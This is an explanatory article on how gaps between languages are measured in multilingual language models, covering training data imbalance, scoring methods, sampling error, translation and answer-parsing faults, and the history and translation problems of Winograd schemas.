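# Gaps between languages in the evaluation of multilingual language models: Winograd, paraphrase and safety tests

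## Multilingual language models and how they are tested

A multilingual language model is a computer program that reads and writes text in many languages, from a handful to more than a hundred. Developers build one by training a neural network on text in all of these languages. The network can then answer questions, translate or classify sentences in each language, though not equally well. A language gap is the difference between a model's score on a task in one language, usually English, and its score on the same task in another. Researchers have often measured these gaps with short puzzles that need common sense and with tests of whether two sentences mean the same thing, because versions of these tests exist in several languages. No such test exists for most of the languages in the training data, so researchers have to infer how a model behaves in those languages, including whether it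 refuses dangerous requests.

### Training on many languages at once

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, write the probability of a text of n tokens as a product, in which each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, until the network is good at predicting missing or upcoming tokens in a very large body of text. The text needs no labels, so a developer can use whatever exists in digital form, but most languages have little digital text.

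English dominates the training text of multilingual models because that text comes mainly from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *mT5*, sorted 71 monthly scrapes from Common Crawl by language and obtained 6.3 trillion tokens. English made up 2.7 trillion, or 43%, and Russian came next with 713 billion. By the estimate they cite, roughly 80% of the world's people do not speak English. Choosing sources by hand reduces the imbalance but does not remove it. Volunteers picked much of the training text for BLOOM, and English still makes up 30% of it. About twenty African languages of the Niger-Congo family, including Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, together make up 0.4 of its 1,610 gigabytes, and one of them, Chitumbuka, has 170 kilobytes, less text than a short novel.

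A high-resource language has a lot of digital text and labelled data for training and testing models, and a low-resource language has little of either. The number of speakers is a poor predictor of a language's resource level. In *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*, Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021) classed Greek as medium-resource and Hindi as low-resource, although Hindi has far more speakers, because their web corpus held 28.8 billion tokens of Greek and 3.4 billion of Hindi. Other studies divide the groups differently.

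Developers can correct for the imbalance by oversampling languages with less text. Xue and colleagues drew text from a language L with a probability proportional to |L|^α, where |L| is the number of pages in that language and α is a number below 1; they chose 0.3. Their corpus has about 3,000 times as many English pages as Swahili ones. Raised to the power 0.3, that ratio shrinks to about 11, so English supplied 5.67% of the training data and Swahili 0.50%. The drawback is that a network trained repeatedly on the same few pages starts to memorise them, and by these figures the model went through its Swahili text about five times while using only about 2% of the available English. With α at 0.7 instead of 0.3, accuracy on a reasoning test rose slightly in Russian and fell by almost five points in Swahili.

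Languages in a multilingual model share its capacity, so adding more languages without enlarging the model tends to lower its quality in each. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Lin and colleagues give it as one likely reason their largest model did worse on English tasks than an English-centred model of similar size.

A model's languages also share a vocabulary, which in three of the four models below is a single list of about 250,000 tokens. Text in languages with little training data tends to be split into shorter pieces, so the same sentence takes more tokens. Script also affects the number of tokens. On average, Lin and colleagues could fit 34.5 English examples from a paraphrase test into their model's input, but only 23.1 of the same examples in Japanese.

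### Four models from 2020 to 2022

Much of the early evidence on language gaps comes from four families of models. *mGPT* (Shliazhko, Fenogenova and colleagues, 2022) describes the family with the broadest coverage of the smaller languages of Russia and its neighbours, such as Tuvan and Yakut.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Languages | Training text | Tokens seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
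| mT5 (Google) | 2020 | 300 million to 13 billion | 101 | mC4, from Common Crawl | about 1 trillion |
| XGLM (Meta) | 2021 | 564 million to 7.5 billion | 30 | CC100-XL, from Common Crawl | up to 500 billion |
| mGPT (SaluteDevices and others) | 2022 | 1.3 billion and 13 billion | 61 | Wikipedia and the web corpus C4 | 400 billion |
| BLOOM (BigScience, an open collaboration) | 2022 | 560 million to 176 billion | 46, plus 13 programming languages | ROOTS, a collection of 498 datasets | 366 billion for the largest |

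mT5 is an encoder-decoder model: one half of the network reads the whole input and the other half writes the output. In pretraining, Google's researchers hid 15% of the tokens, in short runs, and trained the network to restore them. That exercise looks little like a question with an answer, so users generally train mT5 further on a task before they use it. XGLM, mGPT and BLOOM are decoder-only models, which simply predict the next token from the ones before. A user can give such a model the beginning of a text and let it continue.

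BLOOM's training text was designed to leave out Russian, Japanese, German and Korean, and mGPT's list of languages leaves out Chinese. A low score for BLOOM in Japanese therefore has a different meaning from a low score in a language it was meant to learn. However, languages left out by design can still appear in the training text. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports traces of unintended languages in a sample of BLOOM's training text. Thai made up 0.006% of the sample, which would come to about 20 million tokens over the whole corpus.

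The same team trained BLOOM and mT5 further on xP3, a collection of tasks written as instructions with the desired answers. xP3 covers 46 languages, and 39% of its data is in English. The resulting models, BLOOMZ and mT0, follow instructions much better than the originals. Their training included PAWS-X, a paraphrase test in seven languages, so a good PAWS-X score is not evidence that they can do an unfamiliar task. The team kept Winograd-type pronoun puzzles out of the training and used them for testing.

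Assistants have now replaced all of these models. They get much more training after pretraining, on instructions, conversations and feedback about their answers, and they reply in free text, often after written reasoning. Results from 2020 to 2022 show how researchers measured language gaps and what they found in the models of the time, but these results can't substitute for measurements on an assistant of 2026.

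### Ways of testing a model in another language

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on labelled examples of one task. Such examples are plentiful in English and scarce elsewhere, which led to the most common early design, zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. Researchers fine-tune the model only on English examples, then test it in another language, such as Korean. The test is called "zero-shot" because the model has seen no labelled Korean examples of the task, though it may well have seen tens of thousands of English ones. A high score shows that what the model learned about the task in English carries over to Korean.

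Under this design, models that write their answers freely can lose marks by answering in the wrong language. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 on English reading comprehension and then asked it to copy answers out of passages in other languages. From a Spanish passage where the answer was "seis años", it produced "six years". The model had evidently found the right place in the text, but the answer was counted as wrong. Mixing multilingual pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, one part in a hundred, removed most such errors in the smaller models.

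A second design, translate-train, adds machine translations of the English examples into every target language. Researchers can instead fine-tune on human-made examples in the target languages, where these exist. On one question-answering test, the choice mattered a great deal for small versions of mT5 but much less for the largest.

The translate-test method translates test items into English without changing the model's training. Lin and colleagues used Google's translation service, which didn't offer Quechua, to translate the non-English items, then gave them to an English-centred model. This considerably narrowed the performance gap between English and the other languages. The method is a useful baseline for a multilingual model because a user could do the same, but it measures a translator and an English model working together. Lin and colleagues point out that it may also overstate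 how well the two perform, because many non-English test items are themselves translations from English, which translation systems handle unusually well.

Prompting requires no further training. The researcher gives the model the task as text, called the prompt, and examines its output. In zero-shot prompting the prompt contains only the item to solve, while in few-shot prompting some worked examples come first. "Zero-shot" here means no examples in any language, whereas in cross-lingual transfer it means none in the language of the test. The researcher also has to choose a language for the wording around the item. Native speakers can write it, a machine can translate it, or it can stay in English even when the item is in Thai. Lin and colleagues found that English wording often worked best, and that their model scored at chance level on the Chinese items of one test when a native speaker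 wrote the prompt. Shliazhko and colleagues translated their prompts automatically. Sutawika and colleagues picked five prompts at random for each test and reported the median score. Because of these differences, two papers can report different scores for the same model on the same items.

### Scoring a prompted model by likelihood

A base model, one with pretraining only, will not reliably answer a question put to it. It does assign a probability to any text, and evaluators use that to extract a choice. The following sentence is the example that Tikhonov and Ryabinin (2021), in *It's All in the Heads*, use to introduce XWINO, their collection of pronoun puzzles in six languages:

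*The town councilors refused to give the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.*

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve using common sense. In "The city councilors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the grammar allows "they" to mean either group, but readers can infer that it means the councilors. The sentence usually has a twin, here with "advocated" in place of "feared", in which "they" means the demonstrators.

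The template for Winograd items in mGPT's evaluation has slots for the start of the sentence, a candidate and the end of the sentence.

1. The evaluator replaces the pronoun with each candidate in turn. This gives "… because the town councilors feared violence" and "… because the demonstrators feared violence".
2. The model reads both sentences and gives every token a probability, based on the tokens before it.
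3. The evaluator takes the negative logarithm of each probability and adds these up. An expected token adds little to the sum and a surprising one adds a lot.
4. The candidate whose sentence has the lower sum counts as the model's answer.

The two sentences are identical up to "because", so the choice between them depends only on the candidate and the words that follow it. Some invented figures show how this can produce the wrong answer. Suppose "the town councilors" has a negative log-probability of 6.0 and "feared violence" after it has 4.0, while the figures for "the demonstrators" are 4.5 and 5.0. The model gives "feared violence" a higher probability after "the town councilors", which matches common sense. But the totals are 10.0 and 9.5, so the evaluator records the lower one, "the demonstrators", only because that phrase is shorter and more common.

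Other scoring rules are meant to avoid this. Lin and colleagues average over the tokens and leave out the opening that the candidates share. If the councilors' version has seven remaining tokens and the demonstrators' has six, the averages are 1.43 and 1.58, and the councilors win with the lower score. For WinoGrande, a large English set of similar puzzles, they score only the ending that both versions share. In this example that rule also favors the councilors, with 4.0 against 5.0. The same model, with the same probabilities, can therefore be right or wrong depending on the rule. Because a shared vocabulary splits some languages into more tokens than others, the choice of rule may affect languages differently.

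Paraphrase items work a little differently. *PAWS* (2019) introduced an English set of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words, and opens with this example:

*Flights from New York to Florida.*
*Flights from Florida to New York.*

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" use the same words but differ in meaning, so a program that only compares vocabulary will wrongly call them paraphrases. "Flights to Florida from NYC" does mean the same as the first sentence. For PAWS-X, the seven-language version of the PAWS paraphrase test, mGPT's template puts the first sentence, then "right?", then "Yes" or "No", then the second sentence. The evaluator compares "Flights from New York to Florida, right? Yes Flights from Florida to New York" with the same string containing "No". Only that word differs, and a model that generally favours "Yes" after "right?" may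 choose it for every pair in the test.

XCOPA tests, in 11 languages, whether a model can pick which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of a third. The template joins the third sentence to each candidate with "because" for causes and "so" for effects, and the candidate with the lower sum is again taken as the model's answer.

### Chance level and majority baseline

A score is hard to interpret without knowing the chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing. Chance is 50% on tests with two options, such as XWINO, XCOPA and PAWS-X, and 33% on inference tests with three. These figures assume that the model always picks one of the options, as likelihood scoring forces it to. An assistant that replies in free text may pick none of the options or answer a different question, and its accuracy can fall below chance if the evaluator marks such replies as wrong.

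The majority baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. It equals the chance level when the answers are evenly split and exceeds it when they are not. About 44.2% of the English PAWS test pairs taken from Wikipedia are paraphrases, according to the counts in *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (2022). The majority baseline is therefore 55.8%, the accuracy of a program that answers "no" to all 8,000 pairs.

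A prompted model that scores 55% on a paraphrase test in one language and 45% in another may simply favour a different answer word in each. The ten-point difference would look like a language gap, even though the model did not distinguish paraphrases from non-paraphrases in either language. Equal scores can also mislead, because a model that guesses in both languages has a gap of about zero.

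## What counts as a gap between languages, and what can look like one

Researchers usually state a language gap as a difference in percentage points. Scores can differ even when the model is equally good in both languages, for example because the test has too few questions, a translator made a mistake, or the program that reads the answers can't handle French numbers.

### Three ways to state a gap

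Let E be the model's accuracy in English, L its accuracy in the other language and c the chance level. Three common measures are:

- accuracy difference: E − L
- ratio of error rates: (1 − L) / (1 − E)
- share of above-chance accuracy retained: (L − c) / (E − c)

Here are two invented models on a test with two options, where c is 50%:

| | English | Swahili | Accuracy difference | Ratio of error rates | Share retained |
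|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 85% | 10 points | 3.0 | 78% |
| Model B | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 1.3 | 50% |

The accuracy difference is the same for both models. Model A is worse on the ratio of error rates, because it makes three times as many mistakes in Swahili as in English. Model B is worse on the share retained, because it loses half of its above-chance accuracy. The ratio is more useful to someone who acts on the answers without checking them, and the share is more useful to someone who wants to know how much of an ability carries over. The ratio is unreliable when English accuracy is close to 100%, because a change in one or two answers can double it. The share is unreliable when English accuracy is close to chance, because the same change can halve it. Most studies report the accuracy difference, which has neither problem.

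When a test covers many languages, researchers often reduce a model's scores to one number, such as the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, object that a model with equally bad scores in every language has the same "perfect parity" as one with equally good scores. A model with a low Gini coefficient can also have large gaps between languages. Even for the model with the lowest coefficient in their comparison, the average difference between the best and worst languages was about a third of the model's mean score.

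### Sampling error

The questions in a test are a sample of those that its makers could have written, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much. For a true accuracy p and n independent questions, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and about 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of p. The table applies this to XWINO, the collection of Winograd schemas in six languages, for a model with 50% accuracy.

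| Language | Items | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,325 | 1.0 points | ±2.0 |
| Japanese | 959 | 1.6 | ±3.2 |
| Russian | 315 | 2.8 | ±5.5 |
| Portuguese | 263 | 3.1 | ±6.0 |
| French | 83 | 5.5 | ±10.8 |
| Chinese | 16 | 12.5 | ±24.5 |

The standard error of a difference between two separate samples is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For English and French this is 5.6 points, so a gap of less than about 11 points could easily be due to chance. With only 16 schemas, the Chinese scores are close to useless. When Tikhonov and Ryabinin tried three scoring methods on the same model, the English results stayed between 52.3% and 53.6%, while the Chinese ones were 31.3%, 56.3% and 56.3%, or five, nine and nine correct answers. Sutawika and colleagues later expanded the Chinese set to 504 schemas by adding some from another Chinese dataset,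 which reduces the standard error to 2.2 points.

A parallel test set, whose items are translations of one another, allows a more precise comparison. Questions that the model gets right in both languages, or wrong in both, don't affect the gap. If, out of n questions, the model answers u correctly only in English and v only in French, the gap is (u − v)/n and its standard error is roughly √(u + v)/n. With 250 questions, u = 10 and v = 4, the gap is 2.4 points and the standard error is 1.5.

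Another check is whether different models do badly in the same languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues ran seven open models on 15 multilingual tests and measured how similarly the models' scores ranked the languages, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical orders). Agreement was 0.78 on XWINO and 0.31 on XCOPA, the cause-and-effect test, both greater than chance would explain. On average over the tests, scores in a language typically differed by 8 to 9 points from what would be expected given the model and the test. However, all seven models answered the same questions. If the 83 French schemas happen to be hard ones, every model will do badly in French, and the models will agree for a reason unrelated to their ability in the language.

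The model is also a source of chance, because it may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each two-option question correctly in English and a 60% chance in Telugu. If the evaluator asks each question once, the expected gap is 30 points. If the evaluator asks 25 times and takes the majority answer, accuracy is almost 100% in English and about 85% in Telugu, so the gap falls to about 15 points. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) argues that such variation is a key cause of gaps on knowledge questions, and reports that combining several responses reduced them. The argument may not extend to languages that are rare in the training data. The gap is still real for a user who asks once, but the remedy differs from the one for missing knowledge.

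### Models that guess in every language

A model that is guessing shows almost no gap between languages, which researchers call a floor effect. This affected some of the early results. When Sutawika and colleagues tested the largest BLOOM model without worked examples, it averaged close to chance on Winograd schemas, sentence completion and inference. They attributed this partly to untuned prompts. The model's small gaps on these tests are almost no evidence of how well it handled each language.

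Floor effects can also hide differences among the weaker languages alone. Uppadhyay and colleagues sorted languages into five tiers by available resources. On reasoning tests, the average score rose from 38% in the lowest tier to 71% in the highest. For two of the seven models, scores differed little between the lower tiers, as one would expect if a model were close to guessing in most of those languages. A gap is therefore hard to interpret unless the English score is well above chance. When comparing two low-resource languages, at least one of their scores must also be above chance.

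### Different questions in each language

XWINO's six parts come from separate national datasets, so a model may do worse in French because the French schemas are harder. Sutawika and colleagues found that BLOOMZ, their instruction-trained BLOOM, generally scored higher in languages with more training text, but that the pattern was less consistent on XWINO. They suggest that one reason is that XWINO's questions differ between languages. Building the collection may have added to the mismatch, because Tikhonov and Ryabinin discarded items they couldn't convert to a common format, which left 89% of the English items and only 39% of the French ones.

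The mix of correct answers can also differ between languages. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave two small models 190 claims in each of four languages. Professional fact-checkers had refuted 181 of the English claims but only 109 of the German ones, so the majority baseline is 95% in English and 57% in German. Shah counted only "refuted" as a correct answer, so the accuracy figures largely measure how often a model gives that verdict. Llama 3.1 8B scored 80% in English and 18% in Romanian. When Shah had the Romanian claims translated into English, its accuracy rose to 51%. Since the claims were the same, their language must explain much of the gap, but the remaining 29 points could come from the translation, the evidence or differences between the English and Romanian claims.

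*Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare language models fairly across languages, lists further cases. Developers have written school and professional exams for Indonesian, Chinese, Turkish, Arabic and Korean, with questions about local culture. Results on such exams match users' preferences better than results on translated tests do, but equal scores on two of these exams don't mean equal ability, because nobody has matched their difficulty. A grammar test of whether the verb agrees with its subject is trivial in Chinese, where the verb never changes, and hard in languages with many noun classes. The number of items can also vary widely between languages. One multilingual grammar test has 7 in Gujarati and 4,615 in Old Russian.

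### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

Without using test questions, researchers can measure how well a model predicts text in each language. The usual measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives each token. Lower values are better.

Averaging over tokens makes perplexity misleading when the tokenizer splits languages into different numbers of tokens. Suppose the negative log probabilities of the tokens add up to 30 for both an English sentence and its Russian translation, so the two are equally predictable for the model. If the English sentence has 10 tokens and the Russian one has 30, the averages are 3 and 1, and the perplexities are about 20 and 2.7. Russian appears far easier for the model only because the tokenizer cuts it into smaller pieces.

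*Apples to Apples?* tests how much this matters in practice. The researchers compared six measures on new parallel text, using 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. The training texts were translations of one another, with about 20 million words per language, so no language had an advantage in data. Five of the measures divide by the number of tokens, bytes or characters, or depend on the size of the vocabulary. Their rankings largely followed those counts, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.94 in absolute value. Chinese came last per byte and per character because Chinese text is compact. The sixth measure, the plain sum over each sentence, had no significant correlation with any of the counts. It also ranked English ahead of German with either of two German translations.

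The same pattern appeared in multilingual models. By perplexity, BLOOM was better at Russian than at English, Chinese or Arabic, although its developers left Russian out of its training text. The sum per sentence ranked the four languages by their share of the training text. That order is expected only if more data leads to better prediction, which is plausible but not certain. The method needs parallel text, and its rankings were unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and settled at around 500. A language that needs more information to express the same content may also have a higher sum, even if the model has learned it equally well.

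### The wording and language of the prompt

Sutawika and colleagues tested how much the language of the instructions matters by comparing English instructions with machine-translated ones for BLOOMZ and its mT5-based counterpart, mT0. The figures are accuracies averaged over the languages in each test. In XStoryCloze, the model picks the right ending to a short story. In XNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing would score 33%.

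| Test | BLOOMZ, English prompt | BLOOMZ, translated prompt | mT0, English prompt | mT0, translated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XWINO | 60.1% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 66.9% |
| XCOPA | 72.5% | 70.0% | 81.4% | 81.2% |
| XStoryCloze | 81.7% | 80.9% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| XNLI | 53.0% | 37.6% | 48.2% | 39.3% |

On XNLI, machine-translating the instructions from English lowered BLOOMZ's score by 15 points, to just above chance. Poor machine translation explains only a small part of the drop, since BLOOMZ still scored only 40.4% with human translations. BLOOMZ had learned to follow instructions from English prompts alone. A version also trained on translated prompts scored higher with the human translations (43.9%) but lower with English prompts (49.0%, down from 53.0%).

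A test with English instructions measures how well a model serves someone who writes in English about a text in Swahili. Most Swahili speakers will write the whole request in Swahili, and for them the test may understate the gap. But if the instructions are translated, a low score may come from the instructions rather than the task.

### Translation errors and misread answers

Parallel test sets depend on good translations, and even professional translations contain errors. The clearest example is MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school maths problems in English, translated into ten languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) gave it to eleven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using a standard prompt and a standard program for reading the answers.

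The models scored between 94.4% and 98.8% in English. They did worse in every other language, and French was often among the worst. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, a gap of 17.6 points, and the gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 15.2 points. These results are odd because French is a high-resource language and GPT-5 scored 95.2% in Swahili. Most of the French gap came from two faults that all eleven models shared, so its appearance in every model does not confirm it.

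One source of error was the program that read the answers. It deleted commas, treated a full stop as a decimal point and dropped any zeros at the end of a decimal. In French, however, a comma marks decimals and a full stop can separate thousands, so the program recorded "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2 and "18,00", meaning eighteen, as 1800. In Bengali, some models wrote the answer in Bengali numerals. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google, scored 45.2% in Bengali with the original program and 86.4% with an improved one.

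The other fault was in the questions. The German version of one problem asks how many girls are in the girl scouts, while the English version asks how many are not. Another translation says to round prices up instead of to the nearest dollar, and a third turns "5 less" into "5 times less". A few English questions were faulty too. In one, Adrien earns 30% more than Lylah, but the official answer is correct only if Lylah earns 30% less than Adrien, which is a different amount. The team reworded 22 of the 250 English questions to correct them or make them clearer.

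GPT-5's score in French rose 10 points with the better program and another 8.4 with the corrected questions. Its English score rose 2 points, which left a gap of 1.2 points between the two languages. For seven of the models, the table shows the gap between English and French before and after these changes, and the largest gap that remained between English and any other language.

| Model | French gap before | French gap after | Largest gap after |
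|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6 points | 1.2 points | 1.2 (French and Swahili) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 (French and Bengali) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.4 | −0.4 | 1.6 (Thai) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 5.6 (Telugu) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 14.4 | 1.6 | 7.6 (Telugu) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2 | 4.0 | 12.0 (Swahili) |
| GPT OSS 20B | 13.2 | 2.0 | 18.4 (Swahili) |

For the strongest models, the remaining differences amount to a few questions. GPT-5 missed one question in English and four in French. Its French error rate is therefore four times its English rate, a ratio that means little when a model makes almost no mistakes. The smaller models still had gaps of 8 to 18 points in Swahili or Telugu, far more than a few flawed questions could explain.

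The correction method may have made the gap look smaller than it is. The team looked for questions that most of the strong models failed in translation, had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate them, and repeated the process or reworded the question until models could solve it. This removes faulty questions, but it could also remove sound questions that the models failed because they are weaker in that language. The better answer-reading program doesn't have this problem, and it accounts for more than half of GPT-5's improvement in French.

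### English questions seen in training

A model may have seen the test questions, with their answers, during training. Test sets usually appear first and circulate most widely in English, so this could raise the English score and create a gap. Peter and colleagues raise this possibility for MGSM, whose English problems had been public for years.

Rewording test questions is one way to check whether a model has memorised them. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded the 1,267 validation items of WinoGrande, a large English set of Winograd-style problems, so that the blank came at the end of each sentence. They used language models to help with the rewording, made many corrections by hand, and dropped 82 faulty items. All ten models in their main comparison did worse on the reworded sentences. Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, and Llama 2 7B from 69% to 58%.

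Memorisation explains little of this drop. The team searched the public training text of two older model families, Pythia and the first Llama. They found none of the WinoGrande validation items in Pythia's training text and 22 of them (1.7%) in Llama's, mostly in academic papers that quoted them as examples. The Llama models did not do significantly better on those 22. Pythia 12B's score fell from 63% to 52% even though its training text contained none of the items.

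The original Winograd schemas have been on the web since 2012, and earlier work that Gevers and colleagues cite found 58% of them in Llama's training text. On a sample of 100, the score of the largest of the first Llama models fell from 91% to 68% after rewording, about twice its drop on WinoGrande. XWINO's English part includes the original schemas, so memorised items may have raised its English scores and widened its gaps with other languages.

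The team changed the scoring along with the sentences, which weakens the comparison. For the original items, they added up the log-probabilities of the words after the candidate. In the reworded items nothing follows the candidate, so they added up the log-probabilities of the candidate itself, which favours short and common names. Some of the drop could come from that. Whatever the cause, these models scored around 10 points lower after the team moved the blank and reworded the sentences, without any change of language. A translation also rewords the sentence, so a lower score on a translated WinoGrande, such as the Estonian version, may partly reflect the new wording.

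### Real gaps that a test can miss

The faults described so far mostly make gaps look too large. A test can also hide a real gap by being too easy. Peter and colleagues say this may apply to their own result, because the strongest models now solve nearly all of MGSM in every language and a harder test might still reveal large differences.

*XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with five kinds of puzzle that a program can generate at any level of difficulty. In one, the model reads where each key leads from each room, and has to work out where a given series of keys ends. The puzzles are in English, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Tamil and Telugu. Each consists of about five sentence templates filled with codes such as A1234, so native speakers could check all the translations. The formatting rules and instructions stay in English so that trouble following instructions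 doesn't affect the result.

The four models in the study solved almost all of the easy puzzles and almost none of the very hard ones, whatever the language. At difficulties in between, accuracy often fell sooner in other languages than in English. For each language, the researchers fitted a curve of accuracy against difficulty and reported the largest gap between it and the English curve. On the puzzle with rooms and keys, Gemini 3 Flash had gaps of 28 points in Chinese, 45 in Telugu and 53 in Hindi. Translation errors are an unlikely cause, because the researchers found no significant loss when they translated the templates back into English for the languages with the worst scores.

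These figures are from the difficulty level where the gap is widest, and they vary widely between puzzles. On a version of the same puzzle with probabilities, Gemini 3 Flash had no significant gap in any of the six languages. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, scored 25 points higher in Chinese than in English at finding the shortest path through a network of friends. The puzzles are also much longer than most real requests. Even so, the results show that a model can have no gap on simple problems and a very large one on harder problems of the same kind, so the near-perfect scores on the corrected MGSM are weak evidence about harder maths.

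Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, make the broader objection that the usual multilingual tests measure mathematics and factual knowledge, and hardly measure language. They compared six models, three of them versions that reason at length before answering. The models' ranking on a translated maths competition was almost the same as on an English one, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The ranking on the translated competition had no relation to the ranking by users of LMArena, a website where people vote on models' answers, with a correlation of −0.09. The researchers found that most of one model's mistakes on the translated competition were errors of reasoning, including all of its mistakes in French, Russian and Thai. The models also did nearly all their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question.

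This objection applies mainly to comparisons between models. A language gap is the difference between one model's scores on the same problems in different languages, so the model's skill at maths largely cancels out. But a small gap on a maths test shows only that the model understood the questions and could write down a number, not that it can write a clear paragraph in the language.

To test writing, the team had models translate 200 English texts through four other languages in turn and back into English. Another model compared each result with the original and deducted points for errors, and a text passed if it kept at least 80 points out of 100. Gemini 3 Flash passed on 97% of texts across three chains of high-resource languages. Across two chains that included low-resource languages, it passed on 59%, and the next best model passed on 32%. The chain through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish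 and Guarani was the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash passed on 40% of texts there, and no other model passed on more than 15%.

Pass rates on simpler round trips, through one language at a time, had a correlation of 0.94 with the LMArena ranking. With only six models, this means the two rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent models. All seven languages in that comparison were high-resource, so it doesn't confirm the method for languages like Quechua, where the results are most striking. Errors also compound along a chain. If each of five translations preserved 90% of the texts, only 59% would be intact at the end. But the high-resource chains have the same number of steps, so the large difference between the two groups must come from the languages, although the test can't show which language in a chain caused the failure.

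## Winograd schemas in more than one language

Unlike a maths problem, a Winograd schema can stop working as a test even when it is translated faithfully, because it depends on an ambiguity that English grammar allows. *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models* (Yehudai, Cattan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too small." The French word for "trophy" is masculine and the word for "suitcase" is feminine, so "it" has to be translated as *elle*, which can only refer to the suitcase. Anyone who knows the gender of the two nouns can answer correctly without knowing anything about fitting objects into containers.

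### A test of common sense and its defeat

The puzzles are named after Terry Winograd, who used the sentence about the councilmen and the permit in his 1970 doctoral thesis. According to *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (Davis, 2016), the people who wanted the permit were originally women, and Winograd used the sentence to make a point about translation. To choose between the French pronouns *ils* (masculine) and *elles* (feminine), a translator has to work out whether the councilmen or the women feared violence. Winograd later replaced the women with demonstrators, which made the answer clearer but removed the difference in gender.

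In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such sentences as a test of whether machines understand language. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, list the conditions for a valid schema:

- It is a pair of twins that differ in only one or two words, and the pronoun has a different referent in each.
- The meanings of single words don't settle the answer. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is invalid, because pills can't be pregnant.
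- Word association doesn't settle it either. A sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it was going so fast" is invalid, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.
- Both sentences sound natural, and readers understand them easily.

The twin sentences make many simple shortcuts useless. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun gets one twin right and the other wrong, so it does no better than chance. The same is true of a program that relies on any other clue outside the changed words.

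Valid schemas are hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the originals, managed about three an hour, and the collection ended at 285 sentences. The schemas were also hard for programs to solve for several years. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on 60 pronoun problems without twins. By the end of 2019, a fine-tuned language model had reached 90% on the 273 original sentences that most researchers use. People score between 92% and 96% in most studies.

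Kocijan and colleagues concluded in 2022 that AI systems had largely overcome the Winograd Schema Challenge, and that it had never been an adequate test of common sense. Models that chose the right referent often couldn't pick out the right explanation for their choice. Some schemas were also easier than intended. Word association is enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences, and *Back to Square One* (2021) also reports results without them. In one of the 37, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. The roof is the easy guess because people talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees.

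WinoGrande was designed as a larger and harder test. Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 sentences with a blank in place of the pronoun, and an algorithm removed those that simple classifiers could solve. The filtering often removed one twin and left the other, and Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining items have no twin. They also found items that contain their own answer, such as one in which square tablecloths don't cover round tables because "the _ were square". A system soon reached 91%, close to the human score of 94%. Translations of WinoGrande have the same faults as the original.

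### How a faithful translation can spoil a schema

Gender is the most common problem in French. Replacing the trophy with a battery makes both nouns feminine, so the pronoun is ambiguous again, as Yehudai and colleagues point out. The French and Portuguese translators of the original schemas changed some content for this reason, and the Portuguese team dropped eight sentences that it could not translate acceptably. Using a blank instead of the pronoun, as WinoGrande does, only partly solves the problem, because French adjectives also agree with their nouns. If the sentence ends with *trop petite*, the missing noun must be feminine.

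How well a pronoun's gender identifies its referent depends on usage as well as grammar. Native speakers and other experts told Davis that a masculine pronoun for a group of women sounds plainly wrong in French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. In Hebrew and Arabic, people often use the masculine form for women in speech and increasingly in writing, so gender is a less reliable clue.

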